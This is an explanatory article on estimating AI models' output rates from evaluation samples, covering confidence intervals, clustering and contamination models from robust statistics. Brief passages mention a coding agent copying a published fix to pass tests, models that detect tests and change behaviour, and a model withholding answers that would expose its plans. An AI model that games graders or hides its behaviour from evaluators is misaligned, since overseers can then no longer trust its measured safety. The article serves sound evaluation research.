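# Estimating a model's output distribution when some evaluation samples are unrepresentative

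## What a sample of outputs says about a model

Evaluating an AI model means inferring how it behaves in general from a limited number of its outputs. To estimate how often a chatbot breaks a safety rule, for example, a developer samples some of its replies, counts the violations and reports a rate with a margin of error. The standard formulas for that margin hold if the sampled replies are typical of the replies that matter. Sometimes part of the sample is not typical because somebody picked out striking replies, an attacker provoked them, or the model cheated on the task. Statisticians have proved theorems about such cases since the 1960s in robust statistics, the study of estimation from partly bad data, but few researchers have tried them on AI evaluations. Those theorems build on the ordinary theory of samples that contain no bad data.

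### Why one prompt gives many answers

A language model uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the random choice favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token.

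A model can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an experiment in which the company's engineers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The replies differed because the server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size varies with the load. Batch size changes the order in which the chip adds rounded numbers, so the sums differ slightly, and this occasionally changes which token is chosen. When the engineers switched to arithmetic routines that do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

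A model's *output distribution* is the probability of each possible output for a stated set of prompts and settings. It changes with the temperature or the mix of questions. Nobody can write it down in full, since long replies rarely repeat word for word. An evaluation estimates a single number computed from this distribution, the *target quantity*, such as the rate of rule-breaking responses in ordinary use. An *estimator* is the method for calculating that estimate from the data; here it is the share of sampled responses that break the rule. If the whole evaluation were repeated many times, the estimator's *bias* would be the gap between its average result and the target quantity, and *sampling error* would be the scatter of single results around that average. A *confidence interval* is a range computed from the data to allow for sampling error.

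### Two sources of chance

The evaluator draws prompts, and the model then draws a response to each. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the scatter from the choice of prompts data noise and the scatter from the responses prediction noise. Suppose prompt i has its own probability pᵢ of a rule-breaking response. The variance of a single result (its average squared distance from the mean) then splits into two parts:

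total variance = variance of pᵢ across prompts + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Two tasks with the same score can divide this total quite differently. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, compares "Penguins in a Table", word problems about small tables, with "Formal Fallacies", where the model must judge whether an argument is valid. A set of language models averaged roughly 83% on both. On the penguin problems, the models were fairly consistent on any one question, and the questions differed a lot from each other. On the fallacies, the pattern was reversed.

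How much it helps to sample several responses to each question depends on how the variance divides between questions and responses. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a case in which the probability of a right answer is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across questions. The questions then contribute a variance of 1/12 and the responses 1/6. Compared with one response per question, two cut the variance of the average score by a third and four cut it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because repetition reduces only the responses' part, while adding new questions reduces both.

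In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) found that 10% to 34% of the variance in outputs arose within one model. Someone who compares two prompts using one response from each may mistake that noise for an effect of the prompt.

The noise an error bar should include depends on what is being estimated. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the score on a fixed list of questions, from generalized accuracy, the score on the wider population of similar questions. The error bar for benchmark accuracy includes only prediction noise, while the one for generalized accuracy is wider because it also includes noise from sampling the questions. On one science benchmark, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

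### Thirty violations in 1,000 responses

Take a model that gave one response to each of 1,000 prompts, which the evaluator drew at random from ordinary use. Thirty responses broke a safety rule, so the estimated rate p̂ is 3%. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the sampling error, is

√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) = √(0.03 × 0.97/1,000) = 0.0054, or 0.54 percentage points.

When each prompt gets one response, this formula already accounts for both sources of randomness, because data variance and prediction variance add up to p(1 − p) regardless of how much each contributes.

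The simplest 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, from 1.94% to 4.06%. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. The approximation is poor when there are few results. If the model had broken the rule in none of 20 responses, the standard error would be zero and the interval would have no width, even though the model might still break the rule occasionally. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested such intervals on simulated evaluations whose true rates they knew. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or Edwin Wilson's 1927 interval.

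Wilson's interval consists of every rate θ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, where the standard error comes from θ itself, √(θ(1 − θ)/n), and not from the observed share. Solving that condition for θ gives a centre and a half-width. With z = 1.96 and z² = 3.84:

- centre = (p̂ + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n) = (0.03 + 0.00192) / 1.00384 = 0.0318
- half-width = z/(1 + z²/n) × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²) = 1.9525 × 0.00548 = 0.0107

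The interval therefore runs from 2.1% to 4.25%. One can check the upper end by hand. At a true rate of 4.25%, the expected number of violations is 42.5 with a standard deviation of 6.4, and 30 is 1.96 standard deviations below that. For no violations in 20 responses, Wilson's interval runs from 0 to 16%, which is a much more sensible summary of what 20 responses can show.

"95%" means that if the evaluator repeatedly drew fresh samples of 1,000 and computed an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying between 2.1% and 4.25%. A Bayesian credible interval does have that meaning, but only given a prior, an assumption about which rates were plausible before the data came in. With a flat prior, the credible interval here has nearly the same limits as the confidence interval.

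### Several responses to one prompt

Now suppose the 1,000 responses came from 100 prompts, with ten responses each, and the rate is still 3%. If three prompts produced a violation all ten times and the other 97 never did, the evaluator has in effect seen 3 bad prompts in 100, and the standard error of 0.54 points is far too small.

Miller, writing at the AI company Anthropic, took the remedy from the social sciences, where researchers often interview several people from the same household or school. His clustered standard error adds to the ordinary one a term for results that move together:

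√( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s − s̄)(s′ − s̄) )

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different results s and s′ from the same cluster, here the same prompt, and s̄ is the overall average. In the example with three bad prompts, the sum is about 262, and the standard error rises from 0.54 to 1.7 points, the same as for 3 violations in 100 independent observations. Wilson's formula for 3 in 100 gives an interval of 1.0% to 8.5%. If the 30 violations had fallen on 30 different prompts, the clustered standard error would be 0.46 points, slightly below the ordinary one. The correction therefore depends on how the violations are spread across prompts, which can't be determined from the total of 30 alone.

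Miller also computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on real benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered error was 1.34 points and the ordinary error was 0.44. On MGSM, which contains the same maths questions in several languages, the clustered error was almost twice the ordinary one.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models attempt 99 programming problems, five times each under each of two prompt templates. Pooling the five runs as if they were independent gives an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed 99. These errors arise because results rarely changed between runs; on average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. With R runs per problem and a correlation ρ between runs of the same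 problem, the pooled interval is too narrow for new problems by a factor of √(1 + (R − 1)ρ). The median ρ of 0.744 gives a factor of 1.99 for five runs, close to the 2.05 they measured.

On this benchmark, unlimited repetition could narrow the interval for the median model by only 14%. Zhou and colleagues therefore advise running each problem two or three times in a pilot to estimate ρ, computing intervals that treat each problem as one cluster, and using the remaining budget for new problems. Wang found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise and that averaging over repeats helps considerably. The two results are compatible because Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions, which largely cancels differences in difficulty, whereas Zhou and colleagues computed intervals for single models, at a low temperature of 0.3. Temperature matters a great deal. On one coding benchmark,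 Wang found that most of the noise was data noise at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. A value of ρ from programming problems may not hold for safety violations, so an evaluator has to estimate it from the data at hand.

Small samples make all of this harder. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated small evaluations with clustered questions, Miller's clustered errors also missed their nominal coverage, and only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster achieved it at every sample size. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested methods for fewer than 100 items and warns against the bootstrap, a popular way to compute intervals by resampling the data. The paper's software prints no statistics below 15 items. When each task can be run only a few times, *Few Trials, Many Metrics*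 (2026) fits a flexible curve, a mixture of beta distributions, to the tasks' success rates, and reports that results from five trials per task closely tracked a reference with 80.

### The distance between two output distributions

None of these methods compares the distribution that produced the sample with the one the evaluator cares about. Statisticians often measure such a gap by the *total variation distance*: the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Sort a model's responses into three outcomes and suppose the probabilities are these:

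| Outcome | Ordinary use | During the evaluation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and within the rules | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Refusal | 36% | 48% | 12 points |
| Breaks the rule | 4% | 2% | 2 points |

An event can be any outcome or combination of outcomes. The largest difference is for "refusal" (and for its opposite, "anything but a refusal"), so the distance is 12 points, or 0.12. Half the sum of the three differences gives the same number, (10 + 12 + 2)/2 = 12, and this works for any list of outcomes.

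Because the distance is 0.12, the expected share of responses with any yes-or-no property differs between the evaluation and ordinary use by at most 12 percentage points. For rule-breaking, the gap is 2 points. If a share ε of the outputs comes from another distribution, the resulting mixture is within ε of the original. Sorting responses into a few categories can hide differences, so the distance between the full distributions of texts is at least 0.12 and may be larger.

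### What a larger sample leaves unchanged

Every interval above assumes that each output came from the distribution that the target quantity describes. This is also true of the clustered formula, which doesn't assume that the outputs are independent.

Evaluators can make a sample unrepresentative while trying to reduce noise. Miller warns against lowering the temperature for this purpose, and gives the example of a true-or-false test on which the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across questions. At normal temperature, the model scores 67% on average. At temperature 0, it always gives its more likely answer and scores 75%. Its answers no longer vary between samples, but they come from a different distribution, and the score is 8 points too high as an estimate of performance in normal use.

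The wording of the questions can have a similar effect. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, ran seven small open models on eight tasks, once with the original wording and again with many natural rephrasings. In 38 of the 56 combinations, the original wording gave a systematically different score, by up to 15 points. The direction of the difference varied from model to model, so no standard correction is available. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, makes the general point that adding items, prompt variants and repeated runs reduces the noise from each, but does not reduce the effect of a fixed choice such as the temperature or the scoring method, which an evaluator can see only by varying that choice.

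The scoring method is also a fixed choice in the running example, since someone or something had to decide which 30 responses broke the rule. Arawjo shows that when a language model scores the responses, its errors can produce false findings that look significant, even when the model agrees well with human raters. He corrects for this with a smaller set of human labels.

Suppose the true rate of violations in ordinary use is 4%, but the model breaks the rule only 3% of the time under the conditions of the evaluation. If the counts come out as expected, larger samples give the following results:

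| Responses | Violations | Standard error | 95% Wilson interval | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 0.54 points | 2.1% to 4.25% | −1 point |
| 10,000 | 300 | 0.17 points | 2.7% to 3.35% | −1 point |
| 100,000 | 3,000 | 0.05 points | 2.9% to 3.1% | −1 point |

At 1,000 responses the interval is still wide enough to contain the true 4%. At 10,000 it is too narrow, and at 100,000 the bias is almost twenty times the standard error.

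## How unrepresentative outputs enter a sample

In the last example, the evaluation conditions changed the model's behaviour throughout, so no response was quite typical. In other evaluations, most outputs are representative and a few come from a different distribution. How much those few can distort the estimate depends on how they entered the sample.

### What counts as contaminated

An output is *clean* if it comes from the distribution that the target quantity refers to. Any other output in the data is *contaminated*. The *contamination share*, written ε, is the fraction of the sample that is contaminated, or an upper limit that the evaluator assumes for that fraction. (In machine learning, "contamination" often means that test questions leaked into a model's training data, which is a separate problem.)

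Under this definition, whether an output is contaminated depends on where it came from and what we are estimating, regardless of its content. The 30 violations in the running example are clean if the model produced them in ordinary use, and even a harmless reply is contaminated if it came from a different model by mistake. If a tester tricks a chatbot into breaking a rule after forty attempts, that reply is contaminated in an estimate of how the chatbot treats ordinary users, but clean in an estimate of how well it resists such testers.

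A harder case arises when a model exploits the grader. For example, a coding agent asked to repair a bug, with automatic tests to check the repair, may find the published fix in the project's history and copy it. This can be common. Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool, found that one model retrieved the fix this way in 63% of its successful runs on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. Those runs are contaminated if the target is skill at repairing bugs, and the clean outputs would be whatever the model would have written without access to the fix, which nobody observed. But if the target is how the model behaves when it gets a task and an open internet connection, the runs are clean, and deleting them would make the sample less representative. An evaluator can't tell from the transcripts which description is right, so they have to state the target before ε has a value.

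### Five models of contamination

A contamination model is a set of assumptions about how many outputs can be bad, who or what chooses them, and what that choice can depend on. Statisticians call the chooser an adversary, even when it is a software fault or chance, because a guarantee that holds for the worst possible choice also holds for accidental ones.

The oldest model is *mixture contamination*, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964. Each output comes from the clean distribution P with probability 1 − ε and from some other distribution Q with probability ε, so the data follow

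P′ = (1 − ε)P + εQ

Q, the distribution of the unrepresentative outputs, is unknown and can be anything. For example, Bateni and Dalalyan (2020), in *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex*, estimated the distribution of sentence lengths in Alexandre Dumas's books from a sample in which each sentence came from Dumas with probability 1 − ε and from Émile Zola otherwise. A sentence by Zola need not look odd, so deleting the strangest sentences would not remove all of Zola's.

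Bateni and Dalalyan list five models, starting with Huber's. In the table, n is the number of outputs.

| Model | Source of the bad outputs | What the choice can depend on | Number of bad outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | Independent draws from one other distribution, at random positions | The clean distribution, but not the clean outputs | Random, εn on average |
| Fixed-number mixture | Independent draws from one other distribution, at preset positions | The clean distribution, but not the clean outputs | Fixed, at most εn |
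| Oblivious | Any plan made in advance, including outputs that depend on each other | The clean distribution, but not the clean outputs | Fixed, at most εn |
| Parameter | Independent draws from the same family of distributions as the clean ones, with other parameters, at preset positions | The clean distribution, but not the clean outputs | Fixed, at most εn |
| Adversarial | An adversary who edits the finished sample | Every clean output | Fixed, at most εn |

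The mixture model fits a tool that crashes at random. For example, an agent's search tool might fail in 5% of runs for reasons unrelated to the task, after which the agent guesses an answer. The mixture model fits less well if the tool crashes more often on long tasks, because whether it crashes then depends on what the clean output would have been.

Suppose a technician splits 1,000 runs into 20 jobs of 50, and one job uses the wrong instructions. Exactly 50 outputs are contaminated, so this is a fixed-number mixture. If the contamination comes from random crashes instead, the expected number is also 50, but the actual number varies with a standard deviation of about 7. Bateni and Dalalyan show that the probability of reaching twice the expected number is at most e^(−nε/3), which here is less than one in ten million. They therefore treat a mixture with share ε as roughly a fixed-number mixture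 with share 2ε, a step they call somewhat heuristic.

A rigged vote is closest to oblivious contamination. Bateni and Dalalyan give the example of an election in which each constituency reports its vote shares to a central office and a few of the reports are false. Something similar could happen on a website that ranks chatbots by visitors' votes, if a group agreed beforehand to vote for one company's model. The false votes would depend on each other, which a mixture does not allow, but the group would have chosen them without seeing anyone else's. If the group instead watched the running tally and voted only when its favourite fell behind, the contamination would be adversarial.

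A few coins with a different bias in a pile of identical coins are an exact example of parameter contamination. A server with the wrong settings is a looser example. Anthropic reported that, starting on 5 August 2025, a bug sent about 0.8% of requests for its model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. The match is only approximate because a language model's output distribution under different settings doesn't belong to any simple family with a known formula, and a faulty server may also produce text that a working one never would.

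Bateni and Dalalyan's list does not run strictly from the most restrictive model to the most general, although they present it that way. Their inequalities show that parameter contamination is never harder to deal with than oblivious contamination, which comes before it. If each output is scored only on whether it breaks the rule, each distribution is just a probability of breaking the rule, and parameter contamination belongs between the fixed-number mixture and the oblivious model. In general, though, a mixture can include outputs from outside the family that parameter contamination allows, so neither the mixture model nor parameter contamination contains the other.

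Adversarial contamination, also called strong contamination in this literature, is better described as *replacement contamination*. For example, an employee might read all 1,000 transcripts before they go to an outside auditor and replace up to 50 of them. Bateni and Dalalyan point out that this also affects the transcripts left in place. They are all genuine, but they are no longer a random sample of the model's outputs, because the employee's choices depended on what the transcripts contained.

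### Adding and removing

*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) classifies contamination models by whether the adversary sees the clean data and whether it may add points, remove them or do both. In Huber's model, the adversary adds points without seeing the clean data. A hand-picked transcript is usually added by someone who has seen the data, a combination missing from the five models above. For example, a critic might run the model another 500 times and add the most alarming reply to the published sample. The model did produce that reply, but it is no longer a random draw because the critic selected it. If the critic also drops a dull transcript to make room, the addition becomes a replacement.

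Under the definitions in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021), an adversary given a clean sample of 1,000 points and a 5% share may change 50 points, remove 50 or add 52. It may add more than 50 because the 5% refers to the enlarged sample of 1,052.

*Subtractive contamination* removes data from a sample without adding any. Epoch AI, a research institute, notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in a coding benchmark because of infrastructure trouble. If the 23 missing problems were no different from the rest, the sample is slightly smaller but still representative. Statisticians call such data "missing completely at random". If the infrastructure failed on the most demanding problems, the score on the other 477 is probably too high. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas, 2026) gives two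 examples of data that go missing for a reason. People with depression more often hand in incomplete questionnaires, and patients who tolerate a treatment badly drop out of trials.

A model that withholds exactly its revealing answers is the extreme case. Suppose an evaluator asks 1,000 questions about a model's plans, the model refuses whenever an honest answer would expose it, and the evaluator leaves refusals out of the count. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, describe subtractive contamination as a censor that looks at each output x, keeps it with probability a(x) and otherwise blanks it out. The outputs that remain follow the distribution

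p′(x) = a(x)p(x) / (overall probability of keeping an output)

The withholding model sets a(x) to 0 for revealing answers and to 1 for everything else. The match fails if the model gives a bland answer where it would otherwise have refused, because it is then replacing an output instead of withholding it. An evaluator can count refusals but can't distinguish these bland answers from ordinary ones.

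The censor's limit applies to the total share of outputs it removes, so the removed outputs may all be one kind of answer. *Estimation beyond Missing (Completely) at Random* (2024) introduced a milder model, "realisable" contamination, in which every output goes missing with probability at most ε, whatever its content. On average, at least 1 − ε of every kind of answer then survives. *High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (2026) notes that the remaining outputs are a special case of Huber's mixture. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas note that, under this cap, enough data can determine the centre of a bell curve to any accuracy, even when ε exceeds one half. That result relies on the curve's known shape, and a rate of rule-breaking has no such shape. A model that withholds all its revealing answers also exceeds any cap below 1.

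### Contamination rates that differ

So far a single ε has described the whole sample, but evaluators often combine outputs from sources that they trust to different degrees. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, give each data point its own probability λᵢ of being contaminated. They prove that, for data with a limited range such as yes-or-no outcomes, the best achievable squared error in the worst case is, up to a constant factor,

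min over t of [ 1/N(t) + t² ]

where N(t) is the number of points with λᵢ ≤ t. The 1/N(t) stands for sampling noise and t² for the squared bias that contamination can cause. An estimator that uses only the points with λᵢ below the best threshold t achieves this rate, so points above it can go.

The bug in the Anthropic incident affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and the share rose to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August after the company changed how it distributed traffic, as InfoQ (2025) reports. Suppose an evaluator collected 500 outputs in early August and 500 during that hour. Using all 1,000 gives 1/1,000 + 0.16² = 0.027, while using only the first 500 gives 1/500 + 0.008² = 0.002, so the formula favours discarding the later half. If the later rate had been 2%, the full sample would give 0.0014 and the evaluator should keep all the data.

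The theorem assumes that the evaluator knows each λᵢ at least roughly, but no outsider did in August 2025. The model also covers a small trusted sample combined with a large doubtful one, where λᵢ is 0 for the trusted points and close to 1 for the doubtful ones.

### Why rare behaviour is the hard case

Bateni and Dalalyan prove that when outputs fall into a list of categories, the worst-case error in total variation distance is of the same order under all five models: ordinary sampling noise plus a multiple of ε. An error of that size may be tolerable when the rate being estimated is 50%. But when the rate is 3% and ε is 5%, the error can be larger than the rate itself, and its possible direction depends on which model applies.

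Under mixture contamination, chance decides which clean outputs drop out. Vallinayagam and colleagues write this as a condition on every possible outcome x:

p′(x) ≥ (1 − ε)p(x)

With a true rate of 3% and ε = 5%, an average of at least 2.85% of the outputs will be violations, or 28.5 in 1,000, even if the contaminated outputs are all harmless. Under replacement contamination, the employee with 50 swaps finds the 30 violations and replaces them all with 20 swaps left over, so the auditor sees no violations. The two models barely differ in how much they can raise the count, since either can add about 50 violations.

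This gap widens as the behaviour gets rarer. If a model does something once in 1,000 responses, a mixture would have to contaminate half of the sample to halve the observed rate, but replacing a single output can remove the behaviour from a typical sample of 1,000. Diakonikolas and Kane construct an extreme case, a distribution in which only one value ever repeats, and that value equals the mean. Seeing the same number twice therefore reveals the mean, but an adversary who removes the repeated value destroys all information about the mean.

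Deleting the rare outputs takes less power than the replacement model grants the adversary. A filter can do it while seeing only one output at a time, by rewriting every violation before it reaches the evaluator. This works because the filter chooses whether to change an output based on that output's content. Without that choice, even seeing the whole sample is not enough. In the model of Chaudhuri and colleagues, the adversary may know every clean output but can change only those selected by random coin flips, so each violation still survives with probability at least 1 − λᵢ.

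There are theorems that seem to play down these differences. Vallinayagam and colleagues study the task of deciding which of two known distributions produced a sample. They show that mixture, subtractive and total variation contamination require similar sample sizes once ε is rescaled by a factor of about two at most. (Total variation contamination lets the adversary shift the distribution by a distance of up to ε, which can involve both adding and removing.) A simple case shows what the rescaling hides. Let the two candidates be a model that never breaks the rule and one that breaks it 3% of the time:

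- With mixture contamination, no amount of data can tell them apart once ε reaches 2.9%, because the adversary can add violations to the harmless model's outputs.
- With subtraction, the adversary has to remove 3% of the outputs, namely all the violations of the harmful model.
- With total variation contamination, 1.5% is enough, because the adversary can raise one rate and lower the other until they meet.

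The difference between these thresholds matters for a safety claim, even though they are within about a factor of two of each other. An evaluator who finds no violations in a very large sample can rule out the harmful model if the contamination is a mixture with ε = 2.9%, but not if someone may have removed 3% of the outputs.

*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) proves that, for removal, a rule fixed in advance is essentially as powerful as an adversary who reads the whole sample before acting. The equivalence may require a larger sample, and Vallinayagam and colleagues note that it covers only discrete data. They also note that reading the sample first does help the adversary when the task is to test the mean of a high-dimensional Gaussian, the subject of *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023). For a simple count of violations, a fixed filter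 is almost as much of a concern as a dishonest person who reads the outputs before removing some.

### When one cause affects every output

If ε, the fraction of contaminated outputs, is below 1, some outputs are still clean. If the evaluator gives the model the wrong instructions in every run, or the model detects the test and behaves differently throughout, every output is contaminated and ε is 1. Most guarantees in robust statistics require ε to be below one half.

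*The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) notes that the replacement model also covers samples from a slightly shifted distribution, as long as it is within total variation distance ε of the clean distribution. In the earlier table of three outcomes, the distance between the evaluation and ordinary use was 0.12. We can pair the evaluation outputs with imaginary outputs from ordinary use so that the outcomes agree in 88% of pairs, and treat the other 12% as replacements, although no particular output is the bad one.

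The other models need much larger shares to explain the same table. A mixture needs ε = 50% to lower violations from 4% to 2%, and subtraction would have to remove 25% of the outputs to raise refusals from 36% to 48%. Calculating any of the three shares requires knowing the rates in ordinary use, which the evaluator is trying to learn.

It is also easy to confuse the risk of contamination with the share of outputs that are contaminated. If there is a 5% chance that somebody misconfigured the entire evaluation, the expected share of contaminated outputs is 5%, but the actual share is either 0 or 100%. An estimator that can handle 50 bad outputs in 1,000 doesn't help when all 1,000 are bad. The Anthropic incident fell between these extremes, as many users had trouble while others saw normal performance. Two evaluators who tested the model in the same week could have had very different shares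 of contaminated outputs.

Faults in the questions have a similar effect. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. A broken task can spoil every run on it, so with ten runs per task the bad results come in groups of ten, and adding more runs per task doesn't reduce their share. ε = 0.3 becomes meaningful again if we count tasks instead of runs. However, the list of tasks is fixed, so every evaluator who uses the benchmark gets the same broken ones, and agreement between their results doesn't show that the results are right.

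## What more samples cannot settle

Collecting more outputs reduces sampling error but does not lower the contamination share if the new outputs come from the same source. If an agent's search tool fails in 5% of runs, an evaluator with a million runs knows the observed success rate almost exactly but still can't tell how much the failures changed it.

The economists Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski approached such problems in two steps in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (1992), which *Econometrica* published in 1995 as *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*. They first asked what an unlimited amount of data would reveal, then how well a finite sample estimates it. The first step produces an *identified range*, the set of all values of the target quantity compatible with unlimited data and the stated assumptions.

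Collecting more samples shrinks a confidence interval but not the identified range. An evaluator estimates the two ends of that range from a finite sample, so they also need error bars. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) calls the identified range the "ignorance region" and a range that also includes sampling error the "uncertainty region".

### The range for a yes-or-no outcome

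Horowitz and Manski assume that the analyst knows an upper limit on the contamination share. They cite a robust statistics textbook that puts gross errors in routine data at 1% to 10%. That makes 5% a reasonable figure for an example, but nobody has established it for AI evaluations.

Take mixture contamination first, which they call "contaminated sampling". Let r be the observed rate of violations, p the rate among clean outputs and q the rate among contaminated ones. Then

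r = (1 − ε)p + εq, and therefore p = (r − εq)/(1 − ε)

Unlimited data determine r but not q, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Setting q = 1 gives the lowest possible p, and q = 0 gives the highest:

(r − ε)/(1 − ε) ≤ p ≤ r/(1 − ε)

with both ends cut off at 0 and 1. With r = 3% and ε = 5%, and ignoring sampling error, p lies between 0 and 3.2%. At the lower end, the model never breaks the rule and 60% of the contaminated outputs do. At the upper end, the model breaks it 3.2% of the time and the contaminated outputs never do. Both cases produce an observed rate of 3% however many outputs the evaluator collects. Horowitz and Manski prove that nobody can narrow the range without further information. It also stays the same if 5% is only an upper limit on ε, because smaller shares give ranges that lie inside this one.

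For replacement contamination, their "corrupted sampling", let h be the share of the sample in which a harmless output took the place of a violation, and a the share in which a violation took the place of a harmless output. Then r = p − h + a, where h and a together are at most ε, so

r − ε ≤ p ≤ r + ε

again cut off at 0 and 1. In the running example, p lies between 0 and 8%.

Both ranges start at 0 because all 30 violations could be among the 50 contaminated outputs. The upper ends differ because only replacement can selectively remove violations, as the employee's 50 swaps did. Under a mixture, one or two of the 50 displaced clean outputs would have been violations, for a total of fewer than 32. Under replacement, all 50 could have been violations, for a total of 80. When the observed rate is 50%, the ranges are closer, at 47.4% to 52.6% under mixture and 45% to 55% under replacement.

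*Skip sequencing* (2008), a paper on the design of questionnaires, has a similar example from a 1990 survey in which 7.3% of older people said they needed help with bathing. If up to 25% of the answers could be wrong, the true share is between 0 and 9.7% under the mixture formula and between 0 and 32.3% under the replacement formula.

Horowitz and Manski applied their formulas to US household incomes in 1989. The Census Bureau's survey covered about 60,000 households, of which up to 12.1% gave no interview or an incomplete one, and the Bureau filled the gaps with estimates. In the published figures, 51.5% of households had an income below $30,000. If failure to answer had nothing to do with income, the true share was between 44.8% and 58.6%. If it could depend on income in any way, the range was 39.4% to 63.6%. The standard error for a simple random sample of that size would be about 0.2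 percentage points, so interviewing more households at the same response rate would have barely narrowed either range.

### Categories, averages and medians

The same formulas work for each outcome when there are more than two. Suppose the 970 responses that kept to the rule in the running example were 610 helpful answers and 360 refusals. With ε = 5%, the ranges are:

| Outcome | Observed | Mixture | Replacement |
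|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and within the rules | 61% | 58.9% to 64.2% | 56% to 66% |
| Refusal | 36% | 32.6% to 37.9% | 31% to 41% |
| Breaks the rule | 3% | 0 to 3.2% | 0 to 8% |

The three rates can't all be at their upper ends, since they have to add up to 100%. Under replacement, the clean distribution is within a total variation distance of ε from the observed one, and this single condition covers every outcome and every combination of outcomes. If an outcome never appears in unlimited data, its clean rate is exactly zero under mixture but could be as high as ε under replacement.

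The clean average score depends on which outputs are contaminated. Under mixture, it is lowest if the contaminated outputs are the 5% with the highest scores, so the evaluator finds the lower bound by deleting those and averaging the rest. Deleting the 5% with the lowest scores instead gives the upper bound. Under replacement, each deleted output also took the place of a clean one whose score could have been anything, so the evaluator fills the gaps with the lowest possible score for the lower bound and the highest possible score for the upper bound.

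Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks, of which 950 cost $1 each and 50 cost $21 each, for an average of $2. Under mixture with ε = 5%, the clean average is between $1.00 and $2.05. Under replacement, the lower end is $0.95, because the 50 tasks that cost $21 might have replaced tasks that cost nothing. The upper end depends on the most that a task can cost. It is $6.95 if the agent has a spending cap of $100 per task, and $51.95 if the cap is $1,000. Without a cap, there is no upper end for any ε above zero.

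Under mixture, once the observed distribution is known, it limits what the clean part can look like, and the mean of the clean part has a finite range whenever the observed mean is finite and ε is below 1. This does not contradict the familiar warning in robust statistics that a few wild values can move an average by any amount. Horowitz and Manski explain that the warning applies to a sample not yet drawn.

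The median still has a finite range in this example, even under replacement. With ε = 5%, the clean median lies between the 45th and 55th percentiles of the observed data, which are both $1.

### Claims about rare behaviour

Suppose a developer claims that a model does something dangerous in fewer than 1 in 10,000 responses, and the behaviour never appears in an unlimited number of tests. Under replacement, the upper end of the range is the contamination share, ε. The claim follows only if ε is below 1 in 10,000, which allows at most nine unrepresentative outputs in a sample of 100,000. Under mixture, the claim follows for any ε below 1. If the behaviour instead appeared in 1 of every 20,000 outputs, the claim would follow under mixture for any ε below one half, but under replacement only for ε below 1 in 20,000.

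The opposite claim, that the model sometimes does the dangerous thing, is equally fragile under both contamination models. The samples support it only if ε is smaller than the observed rate, since otherwise the contaminated outputs could account for every case.

Rates this low matter because so many people use these systems. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that a harmful reply with a probability of one in a million would occur about once a day in a service with a million daily queries. They estimate such probabilities by sampling from a version of the model altered to be less safe, then weighting each reply by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples they can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals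 with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Methods like these reduce the number of samples an evaluator needs, but they don't relax the requirement on ε. If replacement is possible, a claim that a rate is below one in a billion needs a contamination share below one in a billion.

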